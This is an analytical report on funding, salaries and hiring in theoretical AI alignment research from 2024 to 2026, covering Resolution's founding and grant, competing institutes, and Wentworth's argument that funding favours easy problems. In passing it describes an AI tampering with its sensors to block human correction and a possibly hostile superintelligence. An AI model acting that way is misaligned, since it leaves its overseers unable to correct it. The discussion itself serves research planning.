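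Pay was rising slowly. Timaeus offered $70,000 to $140,000 for jobs starting in April 2025 and $80,000 to $200,000 in the spring of 2026, though the top of the later range included a 25% bonus for working at one of its hubs. By then it had also begun to look for theorists specifically. Applicants for these jobs needed a graduate degree in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science and had to be comfortable proving theorems, but they didn't need to know singular learning theory in depth.

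Timaeus was also starting a fellowship for tenured academics who wanted to keep their university posts. That was sensible, because few people would give up tenure for a one-year contract. Timaeus's director of research, Daniel Murfet, did leave a tenured post in pure mathematics.

### Why the founders wanted one large organisation

Resolution has seven founders. Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from UK AISI, where their team had run the Alignment Project. The founders launched the organisation as Sequent and renamed it two weeks later. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a former colleague had just started a company with the same name.

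Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years. The narrower count based on McAleese's table gave 22 theorists in the whole field in 2025, and the broader one gave 35. Resolution's target isn't directly comparable with these counts, since Resolution also employs engineers and operations staff, and many of its theorists already had jobs in the field. If it reached 60 people, including 30 theorists, and half of those theorists came from Timaeus, UK AISI or other theory groups, it would have added 15 theorists to the field, about two thirds of the narrower 2025 count.

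In June the founders listed five research areas they were interested in: learning theory, game theory, heuristic arguments (ARC's subject), scalable oversight and personas. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help supervise systems that people can't check unaided, for example by having two AI systems debate. Research on personas starts from the observation that a model's traits tend to occur together. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving cited an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to praise dictators. By then he was listing agent foundations and philosophy as separate areas.

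The founders want these subjects in one organisation because they think each can fill gaps in the others. Singular learning theory might show when during training an intervention would have a large effect, but it can't identify what behaviour to aim for, whereas scalable oversight might. A proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate is useless if training never gets the debaters to that strategy, and learning theorists could find out whether it does. Separate organisations that exchanged ideas every six months could do so only six times in three years. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years, so Resolution might reach its full size at about the same time.

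There were also practical reasons. Companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for months, and the founders expect to need good security before a company will share one. A group of five can't easily pay for a security team or for engineers to automate its research. Large donors can also fund a large organisation more easily. The counterargument is that small teams have a clear focus and waste little time on coordination. Resolution's answer is a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors have substantial control over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas. They all report to Irving, so a team could still lose its place if he stopped believing in its work, just as MIRI's theorists lost theirs when their leaders changed their minds.

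The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to models and better information about how companies train them. They decided against it because they expect to find obstacles to alignment as well as solutions, and think it is easier to speak out about obstacles from outside. They also thought that safety research at the companies had narrowed to a few mostly empirical approaches. Clark, in *Import AI 461*, welcomed this independence, even though he co-founded Anthropic, which Resolution may end up criticising. Resolution's independence has limits, because a company that lends it an unreleased model can presumably take the model back.

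### $160 million in six weeks

In July Resolution announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than the $100–150 million it had set out to raise. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. The base grant includes a small regranting budget for good alignment research elsewhere and for shared services that Resolution relies on, so some theorists outside the organisation may benefit.

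The full grant equals 40% of Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025 and is about 109 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for theorists that year. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. In 2016, after an elaborate review of MIRI's papers, the same funder gave MIRI $500,000, about 0.3% as much.

Part of the explanation is that Resolution's founders had better credentials in mainstream AI. Irving played an important early role in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main technique companies use to align their models, and led teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. The funder had probably changed too. In 2016 its advisers thought rapid progress in deep learning would make MIRI's theory less useful, yet the funder made its largest known bet on theory during such progress.

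Sixty people on an average salary of $350,000, with a quarter on top for benefits and other costs, would cost about $26 million a year, so the base grant would cover staff alone for four years. However, Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automated research, which takes a lot of computing. If it spent as much on computing as on staff, the base grant would last two years.

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results, and wants to be ready to ask for at least ten times its original goal. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it before then, several times as many theorists could lose their jobs as when MIRI closed its team.

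### Hires and salaries by December 2026

Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, all formerly of MIRI, now work on Resolution's agent foundations team with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they are continuing research in the spirit of MIRI's. Their current projects are about how concepts form, when an agent deserves trust, and better foundations for game theory. Demski and Eisenstat were already working on the first two while they lived on grants. Resolution's lowest Berkeley salary equals what 393 of the $50 monthly pledges Demski asked for in 2024 would have brought in, before fees.

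Gillen largely shares the pessimism that led MIRI's leaders to close the earlier team. He thinks this research, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, but he still sees some value in adding to the necessary knowledge. He generally gives higher priority to efforts to delay superintelligence. He also said that joining Resolution did not mean the team endorsed everything else it does. This pessimism led MIRI to drop these researchers but did not stop Resolution from paying them, which suggests that Resolution's larger budget and its hopes for automation explain much of the difference.

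Resolution also began hiring philosophers in September. Its advertisement for Berkeley posts, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists salaries for five levels. Engineers in Berkeley get the same salaries. The engineering advertisement also lists remote rates, which apply only in exceptional cases.

| Level | Typical researcher | Berkeley | Remote (engineers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Can take a well-defined project from start to finish | $236,000 | $141,000 |
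| 4 | The same, with more experience | $346,000 | $208,000 |
| 5 | Can lead a larger and more ambitious area | $451,000 | $270,000 |
| 6 | Exceptional candidates | $670,000 | $402,000 |
| 7 | Exceptional candidates | $930,000 | $738,000 |

Resolution's lowest Berkeley salary is above the top of Timaeus's range that spring and more than three times what LSE offered its researcher in economic theory and alignment. It is also close to the $253,000 at the top of Google DeepMind's advertised US range, although Google adds equity, which Resolution doesn't try to match.

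The philosophers are to work on questions such as what honesty means. It could mean never saying anything false, or never leaving anyone with a false belief. A salesman who mentions only a car's good points is honest in the first sense but not the second. Resolution wants to know which sense a model has learned, how training could change it, and which the model should use in a given situation. Other questions are about character, moral competence, and how much conceptual research people should hand over to AI.

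Applicants need a PhD in a relevant subject or a record of rigorous research, though Resolution encourages people who don't meet every criterion to apply. They send a CV and a cover letter of up to 500 words, then have a short interview and take a paid, timed test. The posts are well paid, which is rare for conceptual researchers outside the AI companies, but Resolution is looking for philosophers who want to connect their arguments to experiments.

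Resolution's headcount is harder to establish. In July, a listing for an operations job on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* described an organisation growing to more than 60 staff in six months. In November, Simplify's *Resolution*, a job-site profile, put the staff at between 11 and 50 and listed five open jobs. Neither is a good source, because AI wrote the text of the first and the second shows staff falling by 11% over two years at an organisation founded in 2026. If most of Timaeus's 20 people moved to Resolution, a total of 25 to 50 seems plausible, including the agent foundations team and the UK AISI researchers. Resolution was still recruiting in November, when the Effective Altruism board listed its research engineer job.

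### No places for beginners yet

Few people could go straight from a ten-week fellowship to one of these jobs, though someone with a new PhD who has already run a project alone might qualify for level 3. At the launch, Resolution did not plan to recruit researchers who still needed substantial mentoring, and its founders conceded that they might unintentionally make things worse for this group. They thought other organisations should create postdoc-like positions for young researchers with their own ideas, and asked for suggestions.

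The agent foundations team is likely to be more open. Gillen plans to recruit more experienced researchers first, then interns and junior researchers. Because directors have so much control over hiring, the policy may differ from one area to another.

The founders also acknowledged that experienced people who could start new organisations are scarce, and that Resolution would compete for them. For example, Resolution took the leaders of Timaeus and much of the team behind the Alignment Project, so some university researchers who might have won grants in a second round are probably worse off because it exists, at least for now. The founders hope to compensate by publishing openly, sharing their automation tools where security allows, and urging donors to support smaller groups.

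### What theorists do when AI can prove theorems

At UK AISI, Irving's team tried to speed up alignment research by bringing in more people, while Resolution relies more on AI. Irving argues that AI could speed up theory more than experiments, because a proof can be checked. An AI system can attempt a proof thousands of times and keep only an attempt that passes the check, while an experiment on a current model can succeed for reasons that won't hold for a more capable one.

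AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 made this plan much more credible. When the founders launched Resolution, they gave as their example AI's recent disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had conjectured that, among n points on a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. AI models have become considerably better at mathematics since June, so a theorist who spends most of the week proving clearly stated lemmas is in a weaker position than at the start of the year.

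But Erdős posed a precise question, and alignment has few of those. ARC still has no formal definition of a mechanistic explanation, and agent foundations researchers have been looking for the right definition of trust for years. An AI system could prove many theorems from a bad definition without making anyone safer, so Irving wants theorists who are good at finding definitions. He hopes the right ones are fairly simple, because few first-rate mathematicians have looked for them and there may be no time to build a deep theory.

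Irving gave subliminal learning as an example. Researchers trained a model to like owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. Irving would like the simplest possible mathematical model of training in which this still happens. It might include only the initial training on human text and repeated training on an AI model's own output. Once somebody has found such a mathematical model, AI can do much of the work of suggesting conjectures, proving them and looking for counterexamples. People then have to judge whether the simplified version still resembles real training.

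The founders also want to use theory to screen AI-generated ideas. Suppose AI produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are sound, and experiments wrongly approve one in ten of the others. Then 109 ideas pass, and only 9% are sound. If a theoretical test also wrongly approves one in ten, and its mistakes are independent, about 20 ideas pass both tests and half of them are sound. The gain is much smaller if both tests miss the same errors, which could easily happen when the same AI model designs them. Resolution plans to have models from different developers check each other's work, which should help somewhat.

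Timaeus had already changed its hiring because of automation. It said in its spring advertisement that AI assistants were doing calculations, running experiments and writing code, so the bottleneck was now checking and directing them. It compared this to supervising graduate students and favoured applicants who had done so. Anthropic made a similar argument in November, when it advertised residencies of six weeks to six months for professors and other senior people from technical fields, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It wrote that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters. Its residents will nevertheless work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined.

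Mathematicians usually develop this kind of judgment by proving smaller results under a supervisor. If AI proves the smaller results and employers hire only people who already have good judgment, it isn't clear where the next group of senior theorists will come from. Resolution's founders hope that AI can eventually learn research judgment too, and want to gather data on how their own experts exercise it. By providing this data, the theorists would help automate the part of the job they still do. Irving says that staff should know they won't suddenly lose their jobs to automation, and that they should be able to hold meetings without machines listening. These good intentions would be harder to keep if Resolution ran short of money.

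Nobody at Resolution claims that automation is certain to work in time. Irving explained the danger by supposing that developers get both capabilities and alignment wrong 20% of the time. They can notice a weak model and train a better one, but they may not get another attempt if a superintelligent model turns out hostile. Gillen doesn't know how much AI will help his team, and before joining he worried that research on automation might speed up AI development in general. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid such work and only make better use of existing models.

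### Money from OpenAI and Anthropic, and another new institute

In July, Resolution's founders hoped that the OpenAI Foundation and people who get rich from Anthropic's IPO would soon give much more money to AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote in September that $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. That is a hundred times Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025. Even if the estimate is right, theorists could expect only a tiny fraction of the money, but 0.1% would be $40 million a year.

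The Alignment Project, which both Anthropic and OpenAI backed, is still the clearest case of company money reaching theorists. Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's contribution, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). Donations from individual Anthropic employees are much harder to trace because they can go through funds that pool many donors' money.

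The OpenAI Foundation started with other fields, announcing its first $100 million for life sciences in April and then a programme on jobs. Zaremba introduced the next major programme in June, in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The foundation says its work on model safety will include "foundational research" as well as independent testing and industry standards. The foundational research could be theory or experiments on current models. Paul Christiano's seat on the foundation's board may help theorists, although he would presumably have to stay out of any decision about ARC.

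The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded another new employer, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. RESI wants AI safety to develop as cryptography did. People once invented ciphers and patched them after someone broke them, but modern cryptographers define what security means and prove that a scheme achieves it under stated assumptions. RESI also wants to use AI throughout its research, from suggesting ideas to checking proofs.

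RESI may study subjects such as how to verify work delegated to AI systems, how incentives affect those systems, and what the law could contribute. It plans an active visitor programme, and promises to protect junior researchers' credit and support their careers while everyone shares ideas early. It had not yet chosen the leaders of its working groups when it set out these plans, so the number of jobs is uncertain. Someone with a recent PhD in cryptography or complexity theory may still have a better chance there than at Resolution.

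## Does the job market decide which theory gets done?

John Wentworth, a theorist who lives on grants, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that the way alignment researchers get and keep funding draws them towards easy problems. He compared most of the field to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. If Wentworth is right, the shortage of theory posts affects what the field learns as well as who gets paid.

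### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, each with a fellowship place or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), ARC's problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress and carries on, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't helped with any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives, but that is very hard to measure, while anyone can see that he has produced something.

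This effect could be strong even if nobody is foolish or dishonest, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems, with a 10% chance each year of getting a result worth showing, and 50 choose easier ones, with a 60% chance. If funders review everyone annually and renew only those with a new result, the expected number still funded after one review is 5 on the hard problems and 30 on the easier ones. After two reviews, it is 0.5 and 18. If funders instead waited five years before their first review, about 20 of the people on hard problems would have a result to show, along with nearly all of the others.

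Wentworth's argument rests on the claims that hard problems leave people with little to show when a grant ends, and that their pay depends on having something to show. His conclusion that the field has gone wrong also requires the easier problems to be less valuable. He mostly assumes this, refers doubters to earlier essays, and concedes that the selection effect would exist even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

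### Do hard problems leave people with nothing to show?

They often do. Dovetail's first fellows produced no papers, and Alex Altair, who ran the programme, had gone three years without a result. But Wentworth's example counts against him, because ARC's contest paid people for partial progress on ELK. Jacob Hilton, who won some of that money and now works at ARC, worked on the same problem as Alice, but his career went very differently. ARC had divided ELK into pieces small enough that a few months' work could be judged, though the problem itself was as hard as before.

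Bob's subject, debate, is also a theoretical topic, and the British government later offered grants for proofs about it, so the selection effect doesn't separate theory from experiment. Wentworth says this himself, and has agreed in discussion that interpretability could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long. One reader thought Wentworth was much too sure of both examples, because nobody has proved that a patchwork of partial methods couldn't work for ELK or debate. If that reader is right, Alice may have given up too soon.

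Wentworth's second explanation doesn't involve pay. In his example, a researcher called Carol is studying ELK and notices that an AI could tamper with its sensors, which would destroy the feedback people need to correct it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier within seconds. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that near-future AI systems will solve the hard part. Carol would do the same on a permanent salary. If many researchers behave like her, longer grants won't help much, and the field needs people who can see a way to begin.

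Wentworth thinks this takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. In a later review, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and dismissed his account of researchers' thinking as armchair psychology. That account is hard to test, because Wentworth expects anyone argued out of one justification to find another. Another reviewer found the description of flinching insightful, but thought that people with good taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly.

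Some of the recruitment Wentworth wanted has happened since. ARC hired the physicist Mike Winer, and the Alignment Project is funding work by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Wentworth also wanted the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they would reward each other for progress on hard problems. Silverstein and Ganguli still belong to a physics community, but it has its own views on what is worth publishing.

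### Do funders pay for visible output?

Newcomers often have to show progress early. Manifund's July 2026 round required public updates every quarter, and the Alignment Project normally paid in arrears, after a progress report. An unknown researcher with a one-year grant also has to apply for the next grant months before the first runs out, which leaves less than a year to get a result.

Funders have been more patient with established theorists they believed in. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI without a new review, when MIRI was keeping most of its research private. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended nearly six times as much for Sam Eisenstat in 2025 as in 2024. It also recommended $258,000 for Wentworth, who is a counterexample to the strongest version of his own argument.

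Which researchers a funder trusts depends partly on whom it knows. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers and funders living and working in the same few buildings in a few cities, and concludes that research gathers in a small number of clusters. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI between January 2024 and the article's publication in late 2025. Altair told Transformer that vetting a stranger for Dovetail is much more work than taking someone he already knows. That is understandable in a group of half a dozen people, but it means that a researcher may lose her funding while an equally good one with the right friends keeps hers.

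In the same article, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, says he thinks interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a network, is misguided. He attributes its growth to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked that nobody could resist the subject, because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so this criticism doesn't come from a hostile outsider. These accounts suggest that funders and employers can enlarge a research area quickly, though they don't prove that the subject was a bad choice.

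Companies select theories differently. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. The executive meets two serious thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, and the other has a view that could be loosely interpreted as permitting it. The company adopts the second view, usually in a distorted form, and hires people to work on it. No researcher has to change their mind for this to happen. Kwa, who rejects most of Wentworth's essay, agrees that companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

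A more ordinary pressure comes from publication review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large policy, communications and legal staff checked papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. Researchers who expected trouble with clearance had less reason to start a project. This pressure probably affects experiments more than theory, because a theorem about agents in general rarely makes a company look bad. Theorists are more likely to have trouble getting hired than getting their papers cleared.

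### Is the easier work less valuable?

Kwa thinks that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. On this view, people should work where their effort makes the most difference, and on some important problems it makes almost none. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, written by the organiser of an annual vote on old posts on the forum LessWrong, lists Kwa's review among the more interesting ones.

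Suppose that solving a hard problem would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and solving an easier one would lower it by 0.5. A researcher who raises the chance of solving the hard problem by 0.1 percentage points lowers the risk by an expected 0.01 points. If they could instead raise the chance of solving the easier problem by 3 points, they would lower the risk by 0.015, so they should choose the easier problem, as Bob did. But if they could raise the chance of solving the hard problem by 0.2 points, they would lower the risk by 0.02 and should choose that one, as Alice did, though without her resignation. The choice therefore depends on whether the figure is 0.1 or 0.2, and nobody can estimate such a figure to within a factor of two.

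Wentworth's argument therefore can't show that the field has chosen badly. But if funders behave roughly as he describes, easy problems would attract the most people whether or not they were the most important. The number of people working on a problem would then be weak evidence of its importance, so a subject with only eight researchers may deserve more.

The alignment researcher Leo Gao was more relaxed, replying that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that he was complaining about which alignment work becomes popular, which bothered him more than the amount of bad work. Gao thought AI research had once had that problem too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on how performance improves with scale.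 The field still advanced, but it did so because OpenAI could pay for unpopular research without asking those academics. This suggests that a field can tolerate poor general taste if it has at least a few patient employers with unusual opinions, and theoretical alignment had very few of them.

Another common objection to theory is that it lacks feedback from reality. People are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they can check them against something, and a proof confirms only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A funder who believes this has considered the hard problem and decided that the available method is unlikely to work, which isn't the mistake Wentworth describes. ARC can answer part of the objection by comparing its algorithms' estimates with a network's actual output, but someone looking for the right definition of trust between agents has no comparable test.

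### The dispute of June 2026

These disagreements came up again the day after the nonprofit Sequent (now Resolution) launched, when *PSA* claimed that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. Its two writers soon softened the title, which they called unnecessarily provocative, and said they weren't accusing anyone of a mistake. They had met someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community did this work, and they wanted to correct that impression. Their short list of exceptions left out CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group, and someone there pointed out that it works on alignment too.

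Paul Christiano replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, in which he included research on how to supervise capable systems, how models generalise from their training, what goes on inside them, and how they fail under attack. He expects many lessons from this work to stay useful as AI improves, and thinks it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. But he also wrote that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists predictably underrate foundational work, meaning research into methods that could keep working however capable the systems become. Both sides agreed that few people do foundational work, but they disagreed about what else counts as alignment.

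One commenter explained why someone might be sceptical of incremental work. A team that has to align this year's model will naturally choose whatever improves it most easily, and the easiest improvements at the moment may work only because the model is still weak. Wentworth's selection argument is similar, but it concerns grant renewals rather than product deadlines. Another commenter asked why ARC's speculative form of interpretability should count as alignment when research that builds on existing interpretability doesn't, and the list contains no clear answer.

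Others thought theory was in a slump for reasons that had little to do with funding. One of them argued that five years earlier, many people expected that building human-level AI would require understanding intelligence first, and hoped that the same understanding would show how to steer it. Developers then got there with data, computing power and trial and error, so it became hard to see where an abstract theory of agents would be useful. Christiano answered that ARC's methods are meant for language models. He quoted his essay from ten years before, which suggested that large neural networks might reach human-level ability without new insight into intelligence, and that most alignment research should prepare for this. He also suggested that incremental work keeps gaining ground because, as AI improves, the problems of existing systems come to resemble the ones that worried theorists all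 along, which makes practical research more attractive on its merits.

*PSA* reports that the commenters then argued about how other technologies had developed. People canned food about 50 years before germ theory explained why it kept, and built steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. On the other side, Einstein derived general relativity largely from principles. One commenter added that calculated shapes made stealth aircraft 1,000 to 10,000 times harder to see on radar, while special materials contributed a factor of about ten. Examples like these are weak evidence, because alignment may not resemble any of them.

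The more useful point in the exchange was that the builders of steam engines could learn from explosions, while the builders of a superintelligent system may not get to try again if it turns out hostile. Understanding why a method works is most valuable when the method has to work the first time. A funder who expects many correctable failures should mostly pay for experiments. One who expects a single attempt has reason to fund theory even if it is unlikely to succeed, or to fund efforts to postpone the attempt, as MIRI's leaders decided.

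### Evidence from other sciences

Nobody has measured how funding affects the direction of alignment research, but economists have studied the question in biology and medicine. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) gives its investigators great freedom, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for defined projects, reviews them more often and is less forgiving of failure. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the economists chose 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 and followed their work until 2006.

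These scientists were already outstanding, so comparing them with everyone else would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared changes in their output over time with those of NIH-funded scientists who had similar early careers, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. The HHMI appointments raised total output by around 40% and nearly doubled the number of papers among the 1% most cited. The HHMI scientists also moved into new topics more often and published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones. This fits the idea that patient funding lets people take risks, but HHMI may still have recognised promise that the economists' data didn't capture.

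Hardly any alignment theorist has had terms like these. SFF makes theorists reapply for each grant, and Timaeus and LSE have offered contracts of less than two years. The effect found in biology probably has the same direction in theory, but its size can't be applied there, because a good biology paper collects citations within a few years, whereas a good definition in agent foundations may have only a handful of readers. MIRI had multi-year grants and privacy, and its main effort still largely failed, which is a reason not to expect too much from patient funding.

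Funders can also influence research by offering money for a particular topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the NIH asked for applications on chosen subjects. According to ACSH, he used data from 2002 to 2009 and compared applicants' previous work with the aims of each call. Because the calls differed in how much they paid and in how far they were from each scientist's usual work, he could estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic by a given amount.

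Getting scientists to change research direction takes a lot of money. In the working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, required four times the funding, or another $1 million a year. This implies a starting point of around $330,000. In the published version, he still found that a small change required a substantial sum, but also that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, whose work might more than make up for the extra cost.

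If experienced scientists are this reluctant to move, a field changes direction mainly as people enter and leave it. That supports Wentworth's emphasis on selection more than the idea that grants persuade researchers to abandon their interests. But theorists may need less funding to switch topics than biologists do. A biologist may need new equipment, new staff and several years of preliminary data, while Dovetail expects a mathematician to need about six weeks to learn the basics of agent foundations.

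The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* reports that the scientists in Myers's study responded much more to calls close to their existing research. This helps to explain why the Alignment Project, which sorted its problems by discipline, attracted so many applications, since economists, for example, could apply while still doing economics. Sorting problems this way is efficient, but it favours theory that already resembles economics, cryptography or physics. For a problem that belongs to no discipline, such as when to trust a successor cleverer than oneself, there are no academics doing similar research to recruit.

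Funding interruptions do damage even when the money comes back. Tham (2020) found that NIH-funded laboratories whose renewals were delayed cut spending by more than 20% in an average month during the two years around the delay, and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mostly by paying staff less. Other grants reduced the effect, which is a good reason for CORAL to accept the paperwork of four funders. An independent theorist with one grant has no staff to let go, so they lose their own pay during such a gap.

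### Who kept their topic and who changed it

| People | Had they lost their pay? | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Demski, Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant | Yes, when MIRI closed their team in 2024 | Stayed in agent foundations; joined Resolution by late 2026 |
| Altair | He had no regular employer and paid a fellow himself | Stayed in agent foundations and founded Dovetail |
| Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky | No | Left alignment research for public advocacy and policy |
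| Joe Carlsmith | No | Left Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's AGI safety team | No | Moved closer to the current Gemini models |
| David Dalrymple at ARIA | No | Moved money from machine learning to mathematical tools |

In these cases, the people who lost their pay kept their topic, while those who changed direction still had an income. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if pay determined what established researchers think about. Demski could presumably have earned more by moving to experiments on language models, but he instead asked strangers for $50 a month.

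The comparison has a serious weakness because it includes only people well known enough to be written about. A MATS fellow who spent ten weeks on tiling, failed to get a grant and became a software engineer wouldn't appear in any account of the field. Wentworth's Alice is this kind of person. MATS's alumni figures don't help, because they don't separate theorists from everyone else. The job market may therefore strongly affect whether anyone joins the established theorists, while having little effect on what those theorists work on.

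The job market also affects how much theory gets done. Kosoy kept to her agenda but couldn't afford the mentorship programme that might have given her more colleagues.

### Where the 2026 money went

Most of the new money went to theory that was connected with neural networks or consisted of questions outsiders could recognise as open problems. All five research areas on Resolution's first list have some connection to how companies train or supervise models. A mathematician with no opinion about superintelligence could tell whether someone had answered the Alignment Project's question about the running time of debate.

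There is no sign of comparable funding for Orthogonal's attempt to define an AI's goal mathematically. The learning-theoretic agenda is mathematical, with theorems and open problems, but CORAL's most recent SFF grant was $140,000, and ARIA's project on the agenda had closed by September 2026. One possible reason is that few outsiders understand infra-Bayesianism well enough to see why its problems matter. Kosoy may also have preferred to stay small, or have received unannounced grants.

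The agent foundations team at Resolution is the main exception to this pattern. Its five researchers would cost $1.73 million a year at Resolution's level 4 salary in Berkeley, which is more than SFF recommended for the theorists on its 2025 list. But Coefficient Giving made one large grant to an organisation whose founders had worked on language models and training, and Resolution could then use some of it for agent foundations. The funder may never have had to decide whether to support that research separately. If so, a subject that is hard to justify to outsiders has a better chance of being funded inside a broad institution than in a specialised one, as long as the institution's leaders value it.

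This outcome fits part of Wentworth's argument, because work with recognisable results attracted most of the money. It fits less well with his 2024 statement that his hope for the field was basically dead, since eighteen months later a group of theorists was raising $160 million.

### Money, judgement and changes of mind

A subject can have few researchers for at least three reasons. If money is short, we would expect funders to be turning down theorists they would like to support. If funders think the work is unpromising, we would expect them to be spending on something else. If the researchers themselves have changed their minds about the work, we would expect them to be leaving while someone would still pay them to do it.

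The clearest sign that money is short is that SFF would have given Eisenstat more in 2024 if its budget had been larger. Kosoy's missing mentorship programme is another sign. Both cases predate the 2026 expansion, and together they involve less than one large research team.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the smaller of two possible grants, largely because of how it judged MIRI's work. The safety teams that MATS interviewed in 2024 made a similar judgement when they asked for many people to run experiments and hardly any to invent new agendas.

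The largest single loss was the closure of MIRI's agent foundations team, which happened because its leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, lost faith in the approach. The researchers wanted to continue, so what the leaders saw as a change of their own minds was, from Demski's position, a funder's judgement. Leaders of small organisations often act as both researcher and funder in this way.

The Future of Humanity Institute doesn't fit any of the three, because its university stopped it from hiring.

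The causes can also produce each other. If Kosoy is right about how widely MIRI's pessimism spread, one group's opinion may have influenced other people's funding decisions. The effect of available jobs on researchers' opinions is harder to observe. A young mathematician who finds no posts in agent foundations and several in interpretability has a strong incentive to become more interested in interpretability, and may then sincerely report that the arguments persuaded them.

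Between 2016 and 2026, judgements of the theory seem to have changed more than the theory did. A funder counted the prospect of rapid AI progress against MIRI in 2016, and ten years later Resolution used that prospect as part of its case to the same funder. Demski was still working on trust between agents, and his job prospects had improved mainly because other people had changed their minds about what AI would do for mathematics.

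To find out how often a lack of pay drives people out of theory, a researcher would have to follow newcomers from the start. The 36 people who ticked theory as an interest and received offers from MATS for the summer of 2026 would be a good group, although many of them were also open to empirical work. The researcher could ask them every six months what they were working on, who was paying, and when the money would end. If most of those who gave up theory did so within a few months of a grant running out, Wentworth's account would look much stronger. If most left with a year's funding still in hand, there would have to be another explanation, such as Carol's blank wall or a better argument for doing experiments.
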